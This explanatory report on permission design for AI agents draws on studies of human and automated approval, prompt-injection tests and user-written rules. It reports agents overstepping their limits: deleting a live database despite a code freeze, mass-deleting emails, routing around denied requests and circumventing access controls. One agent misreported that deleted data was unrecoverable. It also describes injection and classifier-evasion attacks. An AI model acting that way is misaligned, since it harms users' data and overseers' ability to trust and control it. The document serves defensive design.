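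Part of the argument still holds, because only the user knows what they want, and both reviewers depend on the user's messages to find out. If the shop's developer writes "clean up the orders table", no model can be certain whether that includes deleting last year's orders.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system that changes the reviewer but keeps the agent's sandbox and limits the same. The paper gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 requests.

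An approval rate of 99 per cent could mean that the actions were harmless or that the reviewer was too lenient. On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of actions in which an agent overreached, for instance by weakening security settings, and 99.3 per cent of actions caused by certain prompt injections. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead it. It also does not check actions inside the sandbox, so it cannot stop an agent from ruining the project's own files.

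Codex's published defaults send approval requests to the user, and auto-review is optional. If a review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

### People and classifiers on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the best direct comparison of human and automated review. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

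| | The tester blocked it | The tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

(The totals, the 800 and the 6 are published figures; the other cells follow by subtraction.) Adding human review to the classifier would have caught six more commands, about half of one per cent. The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

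Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. A developer would probably look harder at a command that threatened their own files. But the gap is so wide that the conclusion would change only if such carelessness explained nearly all of it. The experiment is less informative about false blocks because it counted only dangerous commands.

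Anthropic's data from real sessions support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

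In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injections never succeeded in 720 attempts against any of three Claude models in auto mode. They succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time against an OpenAI model in Codex with Auto-review. The test is weak evidence that auto mode itself is effective, because only 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks off. It is better evidence for Auto-review, because 19.03 per cent succeeded against the OpenAI model without it. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

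Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past Anthropic's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the successful attacks, its miss rate on the full set fell from 12 to 7 per cent, which is still a lot if somebody can keep trying. Attackers can study one classifier that every customer uses in a way they can't study a thousand different developers.

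### What people configure

Studies of public projects suggest that few people write permission limits for their agents. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories and found 6,145 agent configuration files, of which fewer than 1 per cent declared permission limits. By comparison, 33 per cent of workflows for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs such as tests, declared them.

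Madatha calls this result indicative rather than definitive, because it depends on a fragile parser to extract the declarations and on only 31 true positives. Another weakness of the comparison is that many agent configuration files are prose instructions, and Codex's format for them has no place for permissions. A developer who relies on Codex's sandbox would therefore count as having declared nothing. Madatha was also proposing a product that would supply the missing limits.

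The same study found, on stronger evidence, that people copy these files. About 10 per cent were exact duplicates of a file in an unrelated repository, and in three quarters of the matching pairs the two files belonged to different organisations. Developers copied encryption settings from blog posts in much the same way.

Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, looked for the opposite problem, permissions that are too broad. Of 2,660 projects set up for agents, 67 (2.5 per cent) contained a grant that let an agent run almost any command, and 101 (3.8 per cent) contained a skill, a reusable set of instructions, that approved tools too broadly in advance. The researchers first overstated the problem because their scanner counted permission to use `find`, a program that searches for files, as dangerous, since `find` can also start other programs. Claude Code doesn't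 automatically approve that use, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. Their second checking program had not revealed the mistake because it contained the same error.

Private settings are much looser. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for Python and similar programs that have the same effect, but it isn't clear whether those are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of those with a rule, about 24 per cent of users let the agent run almost any command, roughly ten times the share of public projects with a broad grant. Developers seem to loosen permissions on their own machines and leave the shared files unchanged.

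A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command that begins with `python`, and that one settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with `--yolo`. Because they worked at an AI company, these people almost certainly had information about the risks.

CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

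### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, and Lemkin restored it.

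Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production resources during development work. So nobody had decided which database an agent may write to while an application is still being built. Lemkin had made a related decision, the freeze, but only as an instruction to the model. Replit was in the best position to decide which database the agent could write to, because it supplied both of them and hardly any customer wants a half-finished application to test deletions on live records.

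Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. Replit also began work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Separating the databases is a much better fix than adding another warning, because it works even when the model ignores every instruction.

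Wang and colleagues cite the incident twice, once as a failure of open defaults and once as a case of permissions widening over time. The first reading fits better because they attribute the incident to a sandbox that was too broad, and that did not require a series of careless approvals.

### OpenClaw's deletion of an inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a similar accident with OpenClaw. Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing older messages with a shorter summary to make room. The instruction to wait disappeared, and the agent started deleting emails. Messages from Yue's phone didn't stop it, so she ran to the computer and shut the agent down there.

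Yue had made the right judgment and stated it clearly, but she had no mechanism to enforce it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code has the same weakness. Its classifier respects a boundary such as "don't push", but it finds that boundary by rereading the conversation, so compaction can erase it. Anthropic tells users who want a firm guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

Yue could have written one too, if her connection to the mailbox treated deletion as a separate tool. But few people think to look up tool names after telling an agent in plain English to wait. OpenClaw's developers could have made deletion require approval by default and stored the approval rule outside the conversation. They didn't need to know anything about Yue's emails, since nearly everyone would want to confirm before an agent deletes hundreds of messages. A stop command that halts the program without going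 through the model would also have helped.

### Strict defaults and the people who turn them off

The usual arguments for strict defaults are that a new user doesn't yet know what the agent can break, and that losing a database is far worse than having to answer a permission prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident in their survey to open defaults. This is consistent with the two deletions, but they don't report how many people used open and closed products without trouble, so we can't tell from their survey how much safer the closed ones are.

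However, users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93 per cent in an earlier Anthropic engineering post. Most of those commands were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. Together with the results from the 1,053 testers, it suggests that asking about everything by default is less strict in practice than it appears. If a quarter of sessions skip the checks, and people in the rest catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, the default stops about 10 per cent of them overall. An automated reviewer that catches 89 per cent would stop more, even if four in five users switched it off. This estimate is crude because it assumes that real developers behave like paid testers, and because some sessions without checks run on isolated machines, where skipping them is sensible. But the difference is large enough to allow for considerable error.

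These points are not arguments against a strict sandbox. An operating system blocks the thousandth forbidden write as reliably as the first, whereas a person who has seen 50 prompts stops reading them. Sandboxes also reduce the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its prompts by 84 per cent.

Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex's limits frustrated some users so much that they switched to full access, which removed every restriction, including the vital ones. Many of the requests that had annoyed them were for ordinary network calls. A maker can keep more users inside the sandbox by making it easy to permit a single website, so that they don't have to open the whole network to download a file.

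People also pay more attention to some questions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its individual actions. People may reject a plan over taste as well as safety, so the gap overstates how much better they guard against danger when reviewing plans. Still, a shop owner who wants the clerk to read approval requests should send very few of them. If code required approval only for refunds over $100, the clerk might see the $140 refund and two others that day, instead of all forty.

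Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even in auto mode. To follow that advice, someone must decide beforehand which changes are high-stakes. Replit's customers and OpenClaw's users had to write that decision as plain-language instructions to the agent, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

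## An experiment in which users wrote the agent's rules

An enforced rule would have protected Summer Yue's emails. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) give a more general reason to let users write such rules: one policy for a whole product can't suit all its users. If a maker stops its agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's, the rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too loose for one who never wants an agent to send those details.

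In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Users mostly got either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that they could barely inspect or adjust. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. In Anthropic's Claude app, the researchers selected "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times. They also reviewed 21 proposals for research prototypes, of which only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

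They also note that a customer service agent is an exception, because it can't let each user set its permissions when some users want to cheat. The shop has to write the refund limit. But where the user owns the money and the data, it is natural to expect that the user's rules will protect them better than a stream of prompts.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this expectation in August with 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport.

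The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling. These seven actions were part of the script, and no attacker was involved.

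One group approved or refused every action. Another had an automated reviewer that let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. The third wrote rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Yan preselected nothing, so each rule was a required choice in the sense used for the refund limit. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

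| | Approving every action | Automated review with prompts | Four standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference is less certain because it is not statistically significant under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group. The rules cut the number of prompts substantially, but the 13 seconds they saved compared with approving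 each action could easily be due to chance.

Yan had too few rule-writers at first and recruited more for that group alone, which weakens the randomisation. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 had written rules, compared with about 31 in an even split. Either the assignment was uneven or more people gave up on the version that began with writing rules, as happened with Keyczar in the cryptography experiment, where many people gave up.

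### How an "ask" rule returns the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule only postpones a decision. A participant who chose it for spending money still had to decide about the ride, the insurance and the lounge pass one at a time, as if there had been no rule. The 16 people who chose "ask" for all four categories received 13 prompts each, three more than anyone with automated review received.

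With 35 rule-writers and seven overreaching actions each, there were 245 chances to block something.

| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, approved by the participant | 66, refused by the participant |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Of the 148 actions that ran, only 15 ran because a rule was too loose. A person had looked at and approved each of the other 133.

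This explains why writing rules didn't beat reviewing every action by hand, but not why it did worse. The rule-writers approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, while people who reviewed every action by hand approved 40.3 per cent. If the rule-writers had approved at that lower rate, about 80 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about would have run instead of 133. They would then have blocked 61 per cent of overreach, slightly more than the group without rules.

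Part of the difference could come from who saw the prompts, since participants who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see any for it. But this can't explain most of the difference. Of the 31 rule-writers who saw the lounge pass prompt, 19 approved it, compared with 11 of 34 in the group asked to approve everything. Even if the four rule-writers who saw no prompt had all refused, the approval rate among rule-writers would be 54 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the other group.

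Yan's data can't show why the approval rate was higher. Perhaps people who had just set up rules felt protected and treated the prompts as a formality. Participants in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, so that feeling is a poor guide to their actual protection. The rule-writers also didn't always stick to their earlier views. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked everyone about two examples in each category. Rule-writers were later prompted about 56 overreaching actions of a kind to which they had answered "never", and they approved 24.

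If the shop's integrator sets refunds to "ask", they leave each decision to the clerk, who has to make it with a customer waiting and the agent's proposal already on the screen.

### Whether narrower rules would help

The four categories were broad, and a participant who would pay for a ride but not for a lounge pass had no rule that fitted both. People gave different answers to the two examples in a category 66 times, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. But broad categories don't fully explain the "ask" rules. Both of the actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate action. Participants couldn't know this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" for that category.

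A spending limit would not have worked, because the necessary ride cost $35, more than either of the unwanted purchases. Any limit that allowed the ride would also have allowed the insurance and the lounge pass. Rules against permanent deletion, public posts and reading private data would have worked better, blocking four of the seven overreaching actions without stopping anything necessary. The other three, a phone call and two small purchases, matter less.

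Some evidence suggests that people grant standing permissions more readily when those permissions are narrower. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers limited permissions when an agent makes a request, such as allowing searches within one project folder instead of allowing the search tool everywhere. In a test, 16 participants granted a standing permission in 46.3 per cent of decisions with this system, compared with 13.3 per cent when the only standing option covered the whole tool. When the researchers asked for firm prohibitions, participants wrote rules such as never sending a particular tax form to others, and the system correctly enforced 45 of 48. It couldn't interpret vague ones like "don't touch my photos".

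This was a small test of the researchers' own system. Unlike Yan's participants, these participants had a real request in front of them when they chose the rule, which may matter as much as the narrower wording. A guardrail library could combine the two by letting the integrator replay last month's refunds while writing the rules and showing how many prompts an "ask" rule would have caused. Yan similarly recommends showing people examples of what an "ask" rule will send back to them.

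### What the experiment leaves uncertain

Yan ran the automated reviewer, a Claude model, once before the study and used the same decisions for every participant. The model sent 10 actions to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones, and blocked none. Participants in that group therefore made every decision to block, and the model only spared them eight prompts about harmless actions.

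A less cautious reviewer would probably have done worse. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 recorded work sessions through Claude Code's auto mode, it allowed 285 of 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved. In one session, the agent deleted a folder in a different project from the one the user had authorised. Many of the other actions may have been harmless, since the researchers counted any step beyond an earlier approval. Still, Yan's participants would have had no chance to refuse an action that the reviewer allowed.

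The designs also differed in several ways, including when people decided, how much each decision covered and how many prompts they saw. Yan compares whole designs, so it can't isolate the effect of users writing their own rules. No real money or data was at stake, and a single session of about 11 minutes can't show whether people would revise their rules after a month.

Experienced users of coding agents seem to make the opposite mistake. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Yan's participants chose their rules before seeing any prompts, so they might have changed some "ask" rules to "allow" once the prompts became tiresome.

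For a library author, the study's biggest limitation is that its participants were end users, not integrators. An integrator knows which tools the agent has, can test rules against old orders, and is writing for other people. This should make firm rules easier to write. But an integrator can also choose "ask" to pass the blame to the clerk, a temptation nobody in Yan's study had.

### What practitioners say they do

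*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied people closer to the integrator's position. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

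The surveyed practitioners described much firmer limits than Yan's participants set. About 59 per cent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, whereas 10 of Yan's 35 rule-writers chose "never" for private data. Practitioners may be stricter in practice, but survey answers may not predict what people will allow. Yan's participants approved many actions of kinds they had earlier ruled out.

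The interviews suggest that practitioners wanted to know whether an action fitted the task and whether they could undo it. The usual prompt names only a tool or a command, so users have to work out both for themselves. One practitioner preferred to delete things personally and relied on backups.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may come from tiredness or a deadline. Such approvals are a problem for systems that learn from past choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) proposes predicting a user's decisions from context and earlier answers, and asking only when the prediction is uncertain. If the shop's clerk has been approving refunds without reading them, such a system would learn to approve them too. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of involving people in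 permissions, using simulated users, and found that none worked best in every situation.

### What the approval screen contains

An approver can also make a bad decision because the evidence is missing from the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the problem is visible only to someone who knows how the agent made the file.

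In the study, published in November, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Call details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
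| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the interval for the adjusted 7.9-point reduction runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on several linked steps, both detailed screens did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a shop clerk would, which probably kept them alert.

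Better screens take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, the clerk would need 22 minutes a day to review all forty refunds, but less than two minutes to review only the three over $100. A library can therefore put more information on each screen if users have fewer screens to review.

### Deciding how to ask

Even when a library leaves the answer to a person, its author has to decide what the person sees. Suppose the coffee-machine email contains the hidden line about a $900 refund. A bare prompt would ask the clerk to approve `issue_refund`. A library that has the clerk's instruction, the order record and the agent's proposed call could show this instead:

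```
Your instruction: "Deal with the email about the broken coffee machine."
Proposed refund:  $900 to the card ending 7731
Order 1042:       $140, paid with the card ending 2208
Card ending 7731: found only in the customer's email
```

The library should take these facts from the call and the records, because an agent that has followed a malicious email may also describe its action misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues add that the software should check again if the details change after approval.

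The clerk shouldn't have to answer at all here, because code can compare $900 with $140 and one card number with another, and refuse. Hossain and colleagues tested automatic blocking with two small models. Out of 120 malicious runs, it cut the number that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The clerk is more useful for questions that code can't settle, such as whether to believe a customer who says the original card has expired.

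Whoever writes the rules also has to decide how long an approval lasts. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets the integrator mark a tool as needing approval, and the agent then pauses before each call. An approval normally covers one call, but an option extends it to every later call to the same tool in that run. A clerk who uses that option to approve a $5 refund also approves any later refund in the run, even one for $900. According to *Human in the Loop*, from the documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit, a person can "trust" a tool for the rest of a session, but the integrator can list tools that always prompt for approval. Refunds belong on that list unless the library can limit the approval to an amount and an order.

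Refusals need a defined scope too. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues denied several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and found another way to continue. If the clerk refuses a $900 refund, the agent might propose $900 in store credit. A library could let the clerk refuse either only the refund call or any payment on the order, and apply the wider refusal to both the refund and store-credit tools.

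Rules in everyday language create more work for the library. It can't enforce a rule about "spending money" until somebody lists the tools that spend it. Yan built a classifier to make such lists from tools' descriptions, but in a simulation of "never" rules it failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have. The shop's integrator has only two tools and can label them by hand, so the library could require a label for each new tool.

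The library can also help the shop find out whether anyone still reads the prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors and tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often over time. The shop could occasionally show the clerk a fake request to refund a stranger's card, with the payment disabled. If the clerk approves it, the manager can reduce the number of prompts or choose another reviewer before a real request like it arrives.

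## How to sort the judgments: a worked example

The cases so far point in different directions. Cryptographers made working code safer by taking choices away from developers, but browser makers could hardly have chosen one list of scripts for every website. Much of the disagreement disappears once a library author asks four questions about each judgment:

1. Does the right answer depend on facts that only the integrator has?
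2. Is one error far worse than the other in nearly every deployment?
3. Would the integrator notice a wrong setting?
4. Can somebody state the rule exactly enough for code to enforce it?

Here are the answers for one judgment from each case.

| Judgment, and the section that covers it | Facts only the integrator has? | One error far worse? | Wrong setting noticed? | Exact rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
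| Encryption mode (cryptographic libraries) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who may read a table (website and database rules) | Yes | Yes | Only if too strict | Yes |
| Which personal data to look for (guardrail toolkits) | Yes | No | Rarely | Partly |
| What counts as harmful text (content classifiers) | Partly | Only for severe harms | Rarely | No |
| Whether to ask before a tool call (Model Context Protocol) | Yes | No | Only if it asks too often | Yes |
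| Whether an agent may write to the live database during development (default permissions) | No | Yes | Only after the damage | Yes |
| What an assistant may do alone (user-written rules) | Yes, though the user has them | No | Rarely | Only once somebody lists the tools |

When the relevant facts are the same for everyone, the library's author can decide. In the experiment by Acar and colleagues (in the section on cryptographic libraries), working code was far more often secure when the library's designers had already picked the algorithm and mode. A fixed answer will be wrong for many users if only the integrator has the facts. But an integrator may have the facts and still not know how to turn them into a rule. Lovable's customers, for example, knew who should see their orders, but many had probably never heard of row rules.

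If one error is far worse than the other, the author knows what the default should be. Opening a closed table takes a few minutes, but nobody can take back leaked addresses, so new tables should start closed. The words "nearly every deployment" matter because a cut-off that suits a shop with $140 refunds can be badly wrong for one with $10 refunds.

If nobody notices that a setting is wrong, nobody will correct it. Leaving the judgment open is then risky, and a required choice is only as good as the integrator's first guess. People's own impressions are little help in spotting a wrong setting. The rule-writers in Yan's study (see the section on user-written rules) felt about as much in control as the other participants but blocked the least overreach.

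Roughly, a fixed rule suits a judgment that is exact and the same for everyone, when one kind of error is far worse than the other. A default suits a judgment on which most integrators would agree but some have good reason to differ. If answers vary widely and having no answer is dangerous, the library's author should require integrators to choose. A template policy is better for a vague rule that takes expertise to write. The author can leave a judgment open when neither kind of error does much harm.

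### Exact rules and vague ones

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguishes strict policies, such as a list of forbidden words, from fuzzy ones, such as "prevent hateful speech". Enforcement is hard when ordinary code applies the rule the same way every time, and soft when a model judges each case and is sometimes wrong. Soft enforcement is the best anyone can do for a fuzzy policy. Baracaldo objects to soft enforcement of strict policies, especially when a developer just writes the rule into the model's instructions. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for Replit's agent deleting Jason Lemkin's live database. The line "Never refund more than $100" in the shop agent's prompt is another example.

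Pattern matching can enforce only part of "Remove SSN and names", which Baracaldo gives as an example of a concrete policy it can enforce. American social security numbers have a fixed format, but names don't, and a pattern can't distinguish a customer called "Rose" from the flower. An author should split a rule like this and use code for the numbers and a model for the names.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden texts and calls a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. The paper proves that, if a model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, given an exact guard, an algorithm can decide any text by finding a prompt that produces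 it and checking whether the guard blocks it. The prompt is needed because a guard may look at it as well as the text. If no algorithm can decide the policy, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts, and a guard that catches everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

Suppose the shop's agent can write programs, and the shop forbids any program that would ever issue a refund. A program could run a calculation and issue a refund only if the calculation ends. To classify every program correctly from its text, a guard would have to predict whether any given calculation ends. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. But a monitor that watches the program run only has to recognise and stop a refund call, which is easy. Amer and colleagues show that such a monitor can be exact for any list of named actions, provided it sees every action and can stop each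 one.

This is a good reason to put the refund limit at the refund tool, but it doesn't help much with the agent's emails. Code can enforce "send no emails" exactly, but enforcing a rule against emails that give bad medical advice still requires somebody to judge the text.

The theorem doesn't rule out an exact guard for real models, because they have length limits. For texts of limited length, an exact guard always exists in principle, though perhaps nobody knows how to build it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, so a classifier can still be accurate enough to be useful. A vague rule has a more basic problem than the one in the theorem, because no guard can enforce it exactly until somebody specifies which texts it forbids.

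### Seven judgments for a refund agent

Suppose an author is writing a guardrail library for refund agents that can read and send email, and expects all sorts of online shops to install it. One reasonable way to sort seven of the judgments is this:

| Judgment | Treatment | What a new installation does |
|---|---|---|
| Failure behaviour | Default | Stops a refund if its check breaks |
| Credential leakage | Fixed rule | Masks keys in well-known formats |
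| Refund limit | Required choice | Won't start until the shop sets a limit |
| Who approves | Required choice | Won't start until the shop names an approver |
| Forbidden topics | Left open | Restricts no topics |
| Medical content | Template policy | Nothing, until the shop adopts the supplied policy |
| Log retention | Default | Deletes the text of emails from its logs after 90 days |

**Failure behaviour.** The library should fail closed by default, blocking refunds when a check breaks, but let shops change that setting. A late refund annoys a customer, but the shop may never recover a $900 refund to a stranger's card. The shop will also notice quickly if refunds stop, but not if a broken check lets everything through. The best objection to failing closed is that one outage at a fraud-scoring company could stop every refund on the busiest day of the year, and a shop whose refunds average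 $8 would rather pay them unchecked.

When a check breaks, the library should end the refund attempt and tell the clerk, rather than return an error to the model and let it carry on. Baracaldo cites a study of agents that ran into harmless errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7 per cent of the runs with such an error, the agent did something dangerous, like getting around access controls.

**Credential leakage.** Few refund agents need to repeat a customer's cloud password, and masking one does little harm because the rest of the reply stays intact. A leak could be very expensive, and the shop might never find out. The rule is exact only for keys with a distinctive format, so the library's author should build in a short, fixed list of those and let the shop add its own.

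One objection to a fixed rule is that the shop cannot override a false match. If a software shop emailed replacement licence keys that happened to look like cloud keys, it would have to stop using the library. This objection is decisive for a general toolkit, since some companies run agents whose job is to issue keys. It is much weaker for a refund library, as long as the author corrects false matches quickly.

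**Refund limit.** A $100 limit makes sense for a shop that sells coffee machines but is useless for one that sells sofas. The currency matters too, since a default of 100 would be worth less than a dollar in a Japanese shop. The library's author should require the shop to set a limit, because a missing one can be ruinous. The rule is exact once the shop has said whether the limit applies per call, per order or per day.

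The objection is that an integrator could set the refund limit to 999999. The library could then show how many of last month's refunds the new limit would have stopped, and seeing that it would have stopped none should make at least some integrators reconsider. Storing the limit separately from the code that enforces it also helps, because the shop's manager can then change the number without asking a programmer. Baracaldo recommends this arrangement, which comes from older access-control systems.

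**Who approves.** The author can't know whether the shop has a manager, or whether the clerk is the person the manager is worried about. But a shop that must name an approver may take the easiest option and send every request to the clerk, much as Yan's participants mostly chose "ask me first". The library could refuse to let anyone approve their own request, which would help in a shop with several employees but make the library unusable in a one-person shop. The author would then need an exception for one-person shops, which larger shops could misuse.

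**Forbidden topics.** Whether the agent may discuss politics or a competitor's coffee machines is mostly a matter of the shop's taste. Wrongly blocking or allowing a topic does little harm, the rule is vague, and a library author who wrote one would mostly be imposing personal preferences. But if the library leaves the choice open, the shop may not think about topics until somebody posts an embarrassing reply online. A line in the start-up report saying that no topics are restricted would at least prompt the shop to consider the question.

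**Medical content.** The shop rarely deals with medical matters, but a customer might write that the coffee machine has scalded her hand. A good policy has to separate medical advice, which the agent shouldn't give, from reports of injuries, which should go straight to a person. Few shop owners could write such a policy well, so the library's author should supply a draft, preferably written with a clinician's help, and some test messages.

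The objection is serious, because a template protects nobody until a shop adopts it, and a customer who follows bad medical advice never chose the library. A default would reach more shops, but it would probably also block some complaints about scalds. Amer and colleagues argue that extra blocking can't be presumed harmless, because it may withhold a warning that somebody needed. Baracaldo describes a similar conflict between a rule against sending emails and a rule that requires a message to an emergency contact. Some hospital systems handle such conflicts with "break-the-glass" exceptions, which let an emergency doctor open a normally restricted chart. A template is probably enough for a shop that sells coffee machines, but a library for pharmacies should make the policy a default.

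**Log retention.** Logs help the shop find out why a refund went through, but they also contain customers' emails. If the author sets no period, most shops will probably keep everything, because nobody has a reason to delete it until there's a leak. The 90 days are only a plausible figure. A shop may have a legal duty to keep certain records for years, and the author doesn't know which country's law applies. The library can reduce this problem by deleting the emails but keeping a short record of each decision's amount, rule and approver.

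### Default or required choice: some illustrative arithmetic

Requiring users to set a refund limit isn't obviously better than supplying one. The figures below are invented because nobody seems to have measured real ones for guardrail libraries.

Suppose a default limit suits 70 per cent of shops, and 90 per cent of shops keep it whether or not it suits them. Then 63 per cent of shops (0.7 × 0.9) have a suitable limit. Suppose instead that the author makes shops choose a limit, 15 per cent abandon the library because of this, and 60 per cent of the rest choose well. Then 51 per cent (0.85 × 0.6) have a suitable limit.

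| Out of 100 shops | Default | Required choice |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable limit | 63 | 51 |
| Unsuitable limit | 27 | 34 |
| Abandoned the library | 0 | 15 |
| Changed the default (counted as unprotected) | 10 | – |

Let *f* be the share of shops that the default suits, *k* the share that keep it, *a* the share that abandon a library that demands a choice, and *g* the share of the rest that choose well. The default protects more shops when

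*fk* > (1 − *a*)*g*, which is the same as *f* > (1 − *a*)*g* / *k*.

With these figures, a default breaks even with a required choice when it suits about 57 per cent of shops (0.51 / 0.9), and does worse below that.

This count overstates the default's value because it treats an unsuitable limit as no worse than no limit. A furniture seller who keeps a $100 limit has to approve nearly every refund by hand. Suppose a suitable limit saves a shop $1,000 a year, after subtracting the cost of delaying honest refunds, and an unsuitable default costs a shop $500 a year in false blocks. The default is then worth 63 × $1,000 − 27 × $500 = $49,500 across the 100 shops, slightly less than the $51,000 from the required choice. The break-even point rises to 71 per cent.

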